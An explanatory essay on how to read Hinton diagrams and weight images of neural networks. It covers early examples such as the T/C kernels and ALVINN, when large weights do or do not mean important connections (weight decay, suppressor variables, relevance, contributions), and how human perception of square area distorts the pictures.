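In competitive learning, which Hinton describes, a unit's weights do come to resemble its inputs. For each input, the unit whose weights are most similar to it moves its weights closer to that input. Each unit's weights settle at the centre of a cluster of similar inputs, so the weight image is an average of the cluster. Back-propagation has no such rule, and its weight images usually show a contrast between what favours an answer and what counts against it. Hinton's article doesn't interpret any of the nine hidden units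 in its digit network or test what they do.

### Four ways to tell a T from a C

The smallest weight images in the 1986 chapter have nine weights each. Rumelhart and colleagues built a T and a C from five squares each, and trained a network to tell them apart in any position and in four orientations. Moving one square turns one letter into the other:

```
T:  X X X      C:  . X X
    . X .          . X .
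    . X .          . X X
```

The network has a single output unit that should be on for a T and off for a C. Each hidden unit receives a 3 by 3 window of inputs, and the windows overlap to cover the whole field. All hidden units have the same nine weights. To keep them equal, the training program adds up the weight changes computed for each unit and applies the sum to every unit. One small picture, called a kernel, therefore shows the input weights of the entire hidden layer.

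Training found different kernels in different runs, and the chapter draws four of them.

| Kernel | Weights | Response to a T | Response to a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and surround | +2 in the centre, −1 in the other eight cells | One hidden unit gets a total of +1 | No hidden unit gets more than 0 |
| Vertical bar | +1 down the middle column, −1 on both sides | One hidden unit gets +2 | No hidden unit gets more than +1 |
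| Diagonal bar | Positive along a diagonal | Five hidden units come on | Three hidden units come on |
| Compactness | −2 in all nine cells | 21 hidden units go off | 20 hidden units go off |

Rumelhart and colleagues call the first kernel a protrusion detector. When the window is centred on the foot of the T, the centre contributes 2 and the one neighbouring square subtracts 1, for a total of 1. Every square of a C touches at least two others, counting diagonals, so the total there is never above 0. With a suitable bias, one hidden unit turns on for any T and none for any C. An isolated dot would activate the detector most strongly, but the task never includes one.

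The compactness kernel was the most common, and its picture, a uniform patch of negative weights, is the least informative. Each hidden unit has a positive bias and stays on unless part of a letter enters its window. A C fits into a block of 3 by 2 squares, and the windows that touch it form a block of 5 by 4, so it turns off 20 hidden units. A T needs a block of 3 by 3, and the windows that touch it fill a block of 5 by 5 except for four positions, so it turns off 21. The network tells the letters apart by this difference of one unit. No hidden unit detects either letter, and a reader couldn't work out the method from the picture without also knowing the bias and how the output unit adds up the whole layer.

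Rumelhart and colleagues backed these explanations with arithmetic rather than another experiment. This is good evidence because the task has only eight patterns, ignoring position, and a reader can check every case by hand. The drawn values are simplified, though. According to a footnote, the ratios between the weights are about right, but the actual values can be larger or smaller.

The chapter also suggests why negative weights were so common in all its simulations. Early in training, when the network cannot yet solve the task, an output near 0.5 gives a smaller error than a confident wrong answer. The network can reach 0.5 by turning off its hidden units, and negative input weights do that. Some weights later become positive, but most stay negative. This explanation is based on the form of the error measure, and the chapter reports no test of it. If it is right, some of the black in a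 weight image is left over from early training and doesn't mark a feature that counts against the answer.

Because the four kernels solve the same task, none of them shows what the task requires. Shultz and Elman later found that weight diagrams in general occasionally give interesting insights, but that what stands out most is often how complex the weights are and how much they vary between networks trained on the same problem.

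### Filters for a rising tone

The positions in a weight image can represent times and frequencies instead of places in a scene, as they did in Plaut and Hinton's (1987) *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*. Their task imitated a problem in speech recognition, where a listener has to follow formants, the frequency bands in which a voice has most of its energy. The input was an artificial spectrogram with six frequency bands and nine time steps. It contained a single track, which either stayed level or rose through two bands at the start and then levelled off. The network had 54 input units, 24 hidden units and two output units, one for "riser" and one for "non-riser".

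A track could start at any of five times. A level track could lie in any of the six bands, but a riser had to end in one of the top four, which gives 30 level patterns and 20 rising ones. Inputs on the track had a value of 0.4 and the background 0.1. Plaut and Hinton then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the track and 0.1 elsewhere. A riser and a level track with the same start and the same final band differ in four inputs: the two that the rising part occupies and the two that the level track occupies instead. The noise makes the wrong pair stronger in about 1.2% of cases, so even an ideal detector would make some mistakes.

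Plaut and Hinton first trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. It learned accidental features of the noise in those examples and did poorly on new ones. They then trained with 250,000 freshly generated examples, using each one only once. The network's final accuracy was 97.8%, which they thought was probably close to the best possible.

To show what the network had learned, the researchers drew the hidden units' input weights as white and black squares on the grid of time and frequency. Units with a positive weight to the "riser" output were at the top of the picture. Their large weights were mainly in the part of the grid where a rise could occur. Together the units covered every frequency and starting time. Each unit responded to several of the possible patterns, and each pattern activated several units.

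Plaut and Hinton concluded that the filters form an "ecology", in which each fills a niche that the others leave. They argued that a filter is useful only if the output unit can combine it with the other filters to reach the right answer, so the best value of each weight depends on all the other weights. An engineer could not design a good filter in isolation, even with a full description of the signals and the noise. Training finds weights that work together by making many small adjustments to all of them.

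The weights support the part of this claim about coverage, but they are weaker evidence that each filter fills a gap. Plaut and Hinton also plotted the hidden units' activities, and for any one example most units were firmly off, as one would expect of specialists. But their analysis did not include removing a filter to see which patterns the network then got wrong. That test would have been informative because removing a filter with its own niche should harm performance on a particular group of patterns, whereas if several filters cover each pattern, the others might make up for much of the loss.

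Training included a very slight weight decay, which Plaut and Hinton gave as a reason to trust the sizes of the squares. Once the weights stop changing, the decay pulling each weight towards zero exactly balances the push from the error. The size of a weight is then proportional to how fast the error would change with it, which they took as a measure of the weight's importance to the task.

### Finding edges without edge detectors

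Plaut and Hinton's second network had to find a straight edge in an image of 15 by 15 pixels. It had 225 input units, 18 hidden units and 36 output units representing a grid of six orientations by six distances from the centre of the image. On every trial the researchers generated a new edge with a random position, orientation and contrast. After long training, the network did the task almost perfectly.

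Plaut and Hinton found that many of the hidden units' weight images had a patch of one sign surrounded by the other sign, like the regions of an image to which ganglion cells in the retina respond. They reported that the units "do not look like edge detectors", whose weight images would have a dark side and a light side, as in the 3-by-3 example. The weights also extended over much of the image, unlike those of the local detectors in Hinton and Sejnowski's shifter network.

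Plaut and Hinton explained this by saying that many hidden units help to detect each edge, and each unit helps to detect many edges. They attributed the lack of local detectors to the task, in which every image contained only one edge, so combining evidence from the whole image did no harm. They did not report training a network on images with two or more edges, which could have tested this explanation. The result still shows that a network can detect edges accurately without any hidden unit whose weights look like an edge, so the absence of a recognisable feature from the weight images doesn't mean that the network can't detect that feature.

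### ALVINN's pictures of roads

Weight images were most recognisable in a network that steered a van. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper for the 1988 NIPS conference, described this network, the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, which followed roads on the campus of Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and an image of 8 by 32 values from a laser range finder, in which higher values meant closer objects. One more input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 output units. Forty-five outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the current image.

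Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images because collecting enough real photographs would have been difficult. A program varied nearly 200 properties of the scene, including road curvature, lighting, shadows and obstacles. After 40 passes through the images, the network chose a direction within two output units of the correct one in about 90% of new simulated scenes. It also drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus in sunny autumn weather.

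Pomerleau drew each hidden unit's camera weights as one image and its range-finder weights as another, with a row for the weights to the steering outputs and single squares for the remaining weights. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), a report version of the conference paper, includes more of these drawings. The hidden units differed depending on the roads in the training images.

| Roads in training | Camera weights | Range-finder weights | Steering directions that the unit supports |
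|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | One light road on the left | Positive for obstacles on the right, negative on the left | Sharp left |
| Fixed width | Two light roads, slightly left and slightly right of centre | Positive for obstacles at the sides, negative in the middle | Slight left and slight right |
| Fixed width | Hard to interpret | Not described | Three separate directions |
| Varied width | The left edge of a dark road | Positive for obstacles outside the expected road, negative within it | A wide range |

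In the first unit, the three blocks of weights fit a single interpretation. The camera weights favour a road on the left, obstacles there count as evidence against a road through the range-finder weights, and the output weights favour steering left, back towards the middle of the road. The reading of any one block would be open to doubt, but all three are unlikely to fit the same interpretation by chance.

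The unit with two roads shows the limits of the template. The camera image that would excite it most contains both roads at once, a scene ALVINN was not trained to handle. A single road at either position partially excites the unit, which then supports two different directions. Other hidden units have to determine which is right. For the unit with three roads, Pomerleau found the camera weights difficult to interpret and relied on the three peaks in its output weights to identify its function.

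Varying road widths plausibly explain the change from whole roads to edges. A road-shaped filter fits well when every road has the same width, and its position indicates where to steer, but no single shape fits roads of different widths. A left edge alone is compatible with many steering directions, because the middle of the road could be near it or far from it. Pomerleau inferred that units for the left edge would work together with units for the right edge to find the correct direction, but the papers report no test of this.

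Pomerleau had experimental support for the broader claim that the training data determine which features a network uses. Networks trained on different sets of roads developed different weights. But the comparison is informal, because he chose a few "typical" units from a layer of 29 and did not count how many there were of each kind.

The drawings also showed that the range-finder weights were relatively small, which Pomerleau took to mean that the range finder mattered less than the camera for following a road. A driving test supported this conclusion. When the network received the normal camera image with a constant range image that showed no obstacles, its driving did not get noticeably worse. The test concerned a whole group of inputs, so it did not establish what any one hidden unit did. To study individual units, Pomerleau later supplemented weight diagrams with sensitivity analysis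 in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992).

### The later ALVINN and the ditch

Many later accounts use the name ALVINN for a smaller network, which Pomerleau described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It had 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs, and it took its image from either the camera or the range finder, but not both. Pomerleau had found that the camera alone was sufficient on a single-lane road, which agrees with the earlier test. The new version learned from a person's steering instead of simulated scenes. It trained in about five minutes and drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

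Pomerleau's driving network had only five hidden units, so one figure could show the input weights of the whole layer. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* includes all five weight images at four stages of training on a two-lane highway, from the start to the fiftieth pass. The images contain diagonal black and white bands, which Pomerleau identified as detectors for the yellow line down the centre of the road and the white line along its right edge. Networks trained on single-lane roads had detectors for road edges and road-shaped regions instead. Showing every hidden unit avoids the problem of selection. However, the identification of the bands still rests on their shape and position, and the paper reports no test with one of the painted lines covered.

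In another case, analysing the hidden units helped explain why a network drove badly. Pomerleau trained the network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau analysed the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had relied mainly on the position of the ditch, which was on the left on the return trip.

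This explanation accounts for both the good driving in one direction and the swerving in the other. But Pomerleau looked for it after the fault appeared, and he did not report a separate test, such as hiding the ditch from the camera on the original route. The ditch had been a reliable guide throughout training, so it made sense for the network to learn to detect it. Before the return journey, a large band of weights at the ditch's position would have looked like evidence that the network had learned to follow the road. Pomerleau's remedy was to train the network on more varied situations, so that a feature found on only one road would have less influence.

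## Does a large weight mean an important connection?

Most readers of a Hinton diagram look at the biggest squares first and assume that they mark the most important connections. In their 1986 chapter, which includes the shifter network, Hinton and Sejnowski argued that when a network is trained with weight decay, the magnitude of a weight shows how much it matters for modelling the data. This argument holds only under certain conditions, which real networks often don't meet.

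### The argument from weight decay

Let E be the error that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training changes each weight w until E stops falling, which happens where the slope ∂E/∂w is zero. At that point an essential weight and a useless one have the same slope, and nothing forces the useless one to be small. With weight decay of strength λ, the weights settle, as in Plaut and Hinton's filters, where the pull towards zero, λw, balances the push from the error:

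λw = −∂E/∂w

With weight decay, a weight can stay large only if shrinking it would raise the error. The error must rise ten times as steeply to hold a weight at 3 as to hold it at 0.3, and a weight with no effect on the error decays to zero. In a Boltzmann machine, the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to how much more often its two units are on together with data than without. When this change and the decay balance, a small difference remains, and the weight is proportional to it.

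The slope describes the effect of a very small change in the weight, but a reader usually wants to know what would happen without the connection. If the error kept rising at the same rate as the weight shrank to zero, deleting the weight would increase the error by the slope times the weight's size, or λw². With λ at 0.001, that is 0.009 for a weight of 3 and 0.00009 for a weight of 0.3. On this estimate the diagram understates the difference, because the first increase is 100 times the second while the first weight's square has only 10 times the area. But the error usually curves upwards as a weight moves away from its best value, which makes the true increase larger. The extra amount varies from weight to weight and cannot be read from the size of the square.

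Decay also affects how training divides weight among similar inputs. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and a unit needs a total weight of 2 on them. Without decay, training could end with weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, since all three pairs give the same sums. Decay favours 1 and 1, the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which avoids two big squares of opposite colours that partly cancel. With ten identical inputs, however, each weight would be only 0.2, and vital information would appear as a row of small squares.

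### The scale of inputs and hidden units

A network multiplies each weight by an activity, so the weight's size means little unless the range of that activity is known. A weight of 0.05 on an input that ranges from 0 to 100 can change the receiving unit's sum by up to 5, while a weight of 2 on an input that ranges from 0 to 1 can change it by up to 2. A Hinton diagram still draws the weight of 2 with 40 times the area of the weight of 0.05.

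Weight decay does not correct this. If training with decay settles on these two weights, then by the balance equation the error's slope is 40 times as steep for the larger weight as for the smaller. Yet if both inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, deleting the smaller weight changes the sum 6.25 times as much in mean square. The slope does not reflect this because the error curves much more sharply with the smaller weight, whose input has the wider range.

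One remedy is to bring all inputs to the same scale before training. Another is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input before drawing it. In this example, that gives 1.44 for the weight of 0.05 and 0.58 for the weight of 2. The shifter network needed neither remedy because all its inputs were on or off. ALVINN had inputs from two different sensors, so without Pomerleau's driving test, its small range-finder weights would have been weak evidence about the range finder's importance.

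The scale of a hidden unit can be arbitrary as well. Many modern networks use rectified-linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one has input weights of 0.3 and −0.2, a bias of 0.1 and an output weight of 4. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, its total is 0.4 and it adds 1.6 to the next unit's sum. Multiplying the input weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 changes the total to 4 and the output weight to 0.4, so the unit still adds 1.6. The two versions agree on every input, because multiplying a rectified-linear unit's total by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. But the squares for the input weights are ten times larger in the second version, and the square for the output weight is ten times smaller.

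Here weight decay does help, since only one of these equivalent versions has the smallest sum of squared weights, the one where the squares of the input weights add up to the square of the output weight. For this unit, decay on the three weights would favour input weights of about 1.0 and −0.67 and an output weight of about 1.2. Without decay, the scale depends on the starting weights and the path training took.

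### Large weights that remove noise

Even when all inputs have the same scale, a large weight need not mark an input that carries useful information. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, demonstrated this with a very small example. One sensor records a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

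x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, the sensors read 7 and 5, and the weighted sum is 2. A Hinton diagram of this unit has a white square and a black square of equal size. A reader would conclude that both sensors pick up the signal, with opposite sign at the second, although x₂ contains no signal.

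The weight on the uninformative input can even be the larger of the two. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, x₁ averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. x₂ is useful only because its noise is correlated with the noise in x₁ and can help cancel it. Yet the best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, with the same sign. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

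Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need to adjust for age to tell whether a reading is unusual. Age then gets a substantial weight even though it doesn't predict the disease. The paper also suggests that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in images. A dark region in a weight image could therefore subtract the overall brightness of the scene, and isn't necessarily evidence against a road.

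The size of such a weight depends on how well the second input measures the noise. Suppose the shared noise has variance v, and x₂ also has a random error with variance u, independent of everything else. The best weight on x₂ is then −v/(v + u) times the weight on x₁. This ratio is −1 with no error, as before, −0.5 when the variances are equal, and −0.1 when the error has nine times the variance of the shared noise. A large misleading square therefore requires inputs that share a good deal of noise, as neighbouring sensors and pixels often do.

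Haufe and colleagues also proposed a remedy for linear models. They distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly that signal appears in each input. For a filter with a single output ŝ, the pattern value for input j is

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. In the example with the heartbeat, let the signal have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4. The output is the pure signal, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The pattern is therefore 1 and 0, and a diagram of it has a bare cell for x₂. Weights and patterns look alike only when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

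Researchers who study brain recordings now use this conversion routinely enough that MNE-Python, a toolbox for such data, includes it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because the raw weights mix relevant signals with the correlations in the data. It then uses only the magnitude of each pattern value, since the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the researchers labelled the two classes.

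The conversion does not carry over directly to networks that combine their inputs nonlinearly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended it to these networks in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* by working on one example at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the chosen example, then computes a pattern from the training examples nearby. In one test with three inputs, the answer depended on the product of two signals, and the third input contained only the noise that contaminated the other two. Three established methods for explaining single predictions gave the noise input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal needs enough training examples close to the one it explains, and these can be hard to find when there are many inputs.

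In the two-sensor example, though, the connection from x₂ is important to the unit, because without it the output would be the signal plus the heartbeat. The connection's large square correctly shows that the unit relies on x₂ to compute its output, but it would mislead a reader trying to locate the signal. A surgeon who wants to know which brain region produces a signal needs the pattern. Finding out which connections can be cut requires a different kind of test.

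### Large weights with little effect

Some large weights can be removed with hardly any change in the output. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization*, a paper for the 1988 NIPS conference, lists several ways this can happen to a unit with large outgoing weights.

The effects of large weights may cancel. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 4 to each of two units in the next layer. Those two units have weights of 3 and −3 to the output but are otherwise identical, so their contributions to the output always cancel. The diagram shows four large squares, even though the hidden unit has no effect on the output through these connections.

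The receiving unit may be saturated, meaning its total input is so far from zero that the S-shaped curve is almost flat. If a sigmoid unit has a total of 8 from other sources, an extra 4 raises its activity from 0.9997 to 0.99999. At a total of −2, the same 4 would raise the activity from 0.12 to 0.88. The importance of the connection therefore changes from one network input to the next, while the square that represents it in the diagram stays the same.

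The receiving unit may also have very small outgoing weights. If it is a sigmoid unit whose only outgoing weight is 0.01, changes in its input can't change the next unit's summed input by more than 0.01. Finally, the sending unit's activity may be nearly constant, like that of the stuck hidden units Derthick described, in which case it acts only as a bias.

A reader can sometimes find small outgoing weights by following the connections forward in the diagram. The other cases depend on the units' activities, which the diagram doesn't show.

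### Removing a unit and measuring the error

Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring a unit's importance directly. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus the error with it. They tested the idea on a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output, using ten training patterns in which every value was −1 or 1. Input A always matched the correct answer, so the network could ignore the other three. The table gives averages over 100 networks.

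| Input | Correlation with the answer | Weight to the hidden unit | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations. The relevance of B and C is close to zero, but a Hinton diagram would lead a reader to think that the network took some account of them as well as relying mainly on A, because B's square would have 39% of the area of A's and C's would have 26%. B and C have so little relevance because the weights of B, C and D add up to 2.07 at most, which is less than A's 3.15, so these three inputs can never reverse the sign that A gives to the total. This calculation treats the average weights as a single network and leaves out the bias.

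If a unit's activity ranges from −1 to 1, reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change what the network computes. Before taking the averages in this table, Mozer and Smolensky therefore reversed the signs of the input weights in every network whose hidden unit had a negative weight to the output. Otherwise, positive weights in some networks would have cancelled negative weights in others that worked in the same way.

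Removing each unit in turn is slow, because every removal requires another pass through all the training patterns. Mozer and Smolensky found a faster way to estimate the effect of removal. They imagined multiplying each unit's output by a factor, where 1 leaves the unit as it is and 0 removes it. Back-propagation can compute, for all units at once, how fast the error changes as each factor starts to fall from 1. The estimate assumes that the error keeps changing at that rate until the factor reaches 0, the same straight-line assumption as in the argument from weight decay. The estimate can be far off, and removing input A in fact raised the error by 5.36, more than ten times the estimate in the table. The estimates were still good enough to decide what to remove, because they showed that A was the only input that mattered.

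The choice of error measure matters too. In another test, a network had to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the general rule and the other learned the exception. With only the rule unit, the network would be right in 15 of 16 cases, so that unit is clearly more important. When Mozer and Smolensky measured the error as the plain distance between the actual and desired outputs, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the usual choice for training, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The slope of a squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases more accurately than the exception, so those cases added little to the scores.

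Mozer and Smolensky used relevance to trim networks down to a "skeleton" that people could understand more easily. One network classified pictures of trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features. It used nearly all of them because six were partly correlated with the answer, but either of two pairs of features was enough on its own. Repeatedly removing the least relevant input left one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Two features chosen at random would form one of those pairs 9.5% of the time.

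Relevance doesn't distinguish inputs that carry a signal from inputs that remove noise. In the heartbeat example, removing x₂ increases the error, so x₂ counts as relevant. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values across the examples and measures the loss in accuracy, behaves similarly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that this method also assigns importance to the noise input whenever its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative input.

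### Units with overlapping jobs

Removing one unit at a time can also make every unit look unimportant. If two hidden units are exact copies and either is enough for the right answer, each has a relevance of zero, but removing both would ruin the network.

Hinton and Sejnowski's 1986 chapter describes a network designed to have this kind of overlap. It learned to connect 20 written words with their meanings through a layer of 20 intermediate units. Each meaning was represented by a pattern of active features. After training, the researchers removed each intermediate unit in turn and tested the damaged networks, which gave the correct answer in 98.6% of 10,000 tests.

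If each of the 20 units had represented one of the 20 words, removing a unit would have made the network fail on that unit's word. It would then have failed one test in 20, or about 500 out of 10,000, but it failed only 140. The network had evidently spread each word over several units, so the others could usually make up for the missing one. Since there were as many words as units, each unit must also have helped to represent several words.

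A single unit's weights may have no single meaning. Suppose a unit is on for six words, four of which share a certain feature of meaning. A positive weight from the unit to that feature helps produce the correct output for those four words but works against it for the other two, where other units have to outweigh it. The unit's row of squares is a compromise across all six words and need not resemble the meaning of any of them. Someone who names the unit from its largest squares may therefore choose a concept that the network doesn't use.

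The test shows that the typical unit was dispensable, but it averages over all 20 units, so a few could have mattered much more than the rest. Mozer and Smolensky also found in their simulations that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level, even without further training. This surprised them because people commonly assumed that a network with spare hidden units would use them all.

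### Contributions

Relevance gives one number for a unit over the whole training set. In 1989, Sanger introduced a more detailed measure based on the contribution, which is a weight multiplied by the activity that passes through it on a given input. Shultz and Elman explain in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* why this is better than looking at weights or activities alone. A weight of 5 contributes only 0.1 when the sending unit's activity is 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.45 when the activity is 0.9. Sanger also multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive value always means a push toward the correct answer.

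This produces a separate number for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern, which is too many to read one by one. Sanger therefore used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few combinations of numbers that account for most of the variation, on a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. Analysing the contributions to one output unit showed which hidden units jointly influenced it, and analysing the contributions from one hidden unit showed which output units it influenced.

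Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units during training and connect every input and hidden unit directly to the outputs. They trained three such networks to tell which diagonal pair of a square's quarters a point lay in. The networks ended up with different numbers of hidden units, and their solutions differed in detail. Judged by their weights, the three solutions would have looked unrelated, but in each network the contributions for the 100 training points fell into four groups of 25, one for each quarter of the square.

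The contributions also showed more clearly what a hidden unit did in networks that compared the sum of two digits with a third number. The unit mainly separated equal from unequal cases. It did not need to add the digits, because every unit already sums its inputs.

Shultz and Elman noticed a drawback to multiplying by the sign of the correct answer in a harder task with two interlocking spirals. The network does not receive the correct answer as part of its input, and including it in the analysis seemed to hide part of how the network told the spirals apart. Leaving it out describes the network's processing more faithfully, but no longer shows which contributions helped and which did harm.

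Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* uses contributions to predict the effect of damage. The method divides each contribution by the receiving unit's total, including its threshold. If the ratio is greater than 1, removing the connection reverses the sign of the total. In the worked example of a Hinton diagram with two receiving units, inputs 1 and 2 contributed 3.0 and −1.5 to unit A, for a total of 1.5. The ratio for input 1 is 2, and removing its connection changes the total to −1.5. In a network with outputs close to 0 or 1, a change like this usually reverses the answer.

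Bullinaria and Chater had counted such cases in a simple network trained with different numbers of hidden units. With the minimum number, every pattern depended on at least one connection whose removal would reverse an answer, but with more than about 150 hidden units, no pattern did. Removing even the connection with the biggest square from these larger networks would not change any answer, so ranking the squares by size would not have identified any connection that the network depended on.

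### Testing a unit with chosen inputs

Pomerleau found that weight diagrams worked better for driving than for most tasks, because both the road and the steering directions have a spatial layout. But some of ALVINN's largest weights did not fit the explanations. The unit that detected a road on the left had negative weights in the middle of that road. According to Pomerleau, the unit detected a road-shaped region but relied most on its borders. The same unit had positive weights on the right side of the image, and it responded slightly to roads just right of centre. The unit that detected the left edge of a road had large weights from the far right column of the image, which Pomerleau called puzzling and left unexplained. For other hidden units, the diagram showed plenty of structure but no obvious purpose.

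Hidden-unit sensitivity analysis replaces this kind of inspection with an experiment. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) presented the technique in a conference paper, *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*, and Pomerleau's thesis describes the procedure. It resembles the way neuroscientists study vision, by showing an animal many stimuli and recording when a particular neuron responds. The experimenter gives the network images in which the road's position and orientation vary systematically, and records a hidden unit's activity for each image. The results form a surface over the positions and orientations, whose height shows how active the unit was. Because the network has only three layers, the experimenter can also work out how the unit affects the steering in each situation.

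The recorded activity reflects the bias, any saturation and how the 960 pixels of a real scene vary together, all of which a reader has to guess from a weight image. However, the results apply only to the kinds of variation that the experimenter chose. For example, moving a road around in images without a ditch would not have revealed that one network steered by the ditch.

### Using all of the output weights at once

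Bullinaria's main example is a network that reads words aloud. It has 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needs, because Bullinaria wanted it to survive damage as a brain does. The network learned to pronounce all 2,998 one-syllable English words in its training set, including irregular ones, and it gave acceptable pronunciations for 98.8% of 166 made-up words. Each letter in its context produces a pattern of 300 hidden activities, which one can treat as a point in 300-dimensional space.

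Several standard methods of reducing these points to a picture gave misleading results. Cluster analysis, which groups points that are close together, put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. These methods treat every hidden unit as equally important, while the network gives each one a different weight for each sound.

Discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups, also failed. It perfectly separated 160 examples of the long and short sounds of "i", but it did the same after Bullinaria had divided those examples into two groups at random. With 300 dimensions and only 160 points, some direction will separate almost any two groups, whether or not the network uses it.

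Bullinaria solved this by using directions that the network had learned. The weights from the hidden layer to one output unit define a direction in the space of hidden activities. A point's position along this direction gives the output unit's total input, apart from the threshold, and so determines the answer. Bullinaria plotted the total for the long "i" against the total for the short "i". Words with the two sounds formed clearly separate groups, and the exceptions now appeared on the correct side.

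The plot indicates how close the network came to a mistake, which neither the squares nor the final answers show. The points nearest the border included exceptions such as "pint", words such as "hive" that have irregular neighbours, and "wind", which has two pronunciations. Discriminant analysis, using a much larger set of examples, found a direction at an angle of 113 degrees to the one the network used. In a version with 30 hidden units the angle was only 24 degrees, so the spare units caused most of the discrepancy.

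An output-weight projection uses all 300 weights together without assigning a role to any single weight. It is simple to draw only when each output unit has a clear meaning, as in this network, where each unit stands for a speech sound.

Bullinaria also used the projections to track the effects of damage that multiplies every weight and threshold by the same number below 1. The hidden activities all move towards 0.5, and the points drift across the plot in roughly parallel lines. The points closest to a border cross it first, so the network begins to mispronounce rare exceptions while it still reads regular words correctly. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make similar mistakes. A Hinton diagram that sets its scale by the largest weight would look the same before and after this damage.

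## How can the drawing itself mislead?

Even when a program draws a Hinton diagram correctly and the weights mean what they seem to mean, a reader can misjudge the sizes or see the wrong pattern. Some of these mistakes come from human vision, and others from choices about scale and order that are easy to overlook in the finished diagram.

### How big does a square look?

The rule makes each square's area proportional to its weight, but perceived size grows more slowly than area. The psychologist S. S. Stevens described relations of this kind with a power law,

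p = k a^α

where a is the actual magnitude, p is the perceived magnitude, k is a constant and α depends on what people are judging. If one area is r times another, it looks r^α times as large, so people see the ratio correctly only when α is 1. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, note that across many experiments α tends to be close to 1 for lengths and below 1 for areas. Ward (1997), in *Measurement versus Detection*, gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for lengths and 0.6 to 0.9 for areas.

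| True ratio of two weights | Apparent ratio if α = 0.6 | If α = 0.7 | If α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 63.1 |

In the worked example of a Hinton diagram, unit A had weights of 3.0 and 0.2, a ratio of 15. To a viewer who perceives area with an exponent of 0.7, the large square would look less than seven times the size of the small one. This error always leads readers to overestimate small weights relative to large ones.

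Some viewers may compare lengths instead of areas. Cleveland and McGill point out that a person looking at circles might well compare their diameters. To someone who compares the sides of squares in the same way, a weight four times as large as another will look only twice as large.

A program could compensate by exaggerating the differences in area. For an exponent of 0.7, it would make each side proportional to |w|^(1/1.4) instead of |w|^(1/2), so that perceived size would be proportional to the weight's magnitude. But Cleveland and McGill cite reasons against such corrections, including that the exponent varies from person to person. In the corrected picture, a viewer with an exponent of 0.9 would see a fourfold difference in weight as almost sixfold.

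The exponent also depends on what else is in view. In *Size judgment*, Macmillan, Moschetto and colleagues found that when people judged the size of circles, the exponent was higher if a standard figure was present for comparison. A labelled reference square beside a Hinton diagram might therefore help, although the experiment used circles, not a crowded grid of squares.

### White squares and black squares

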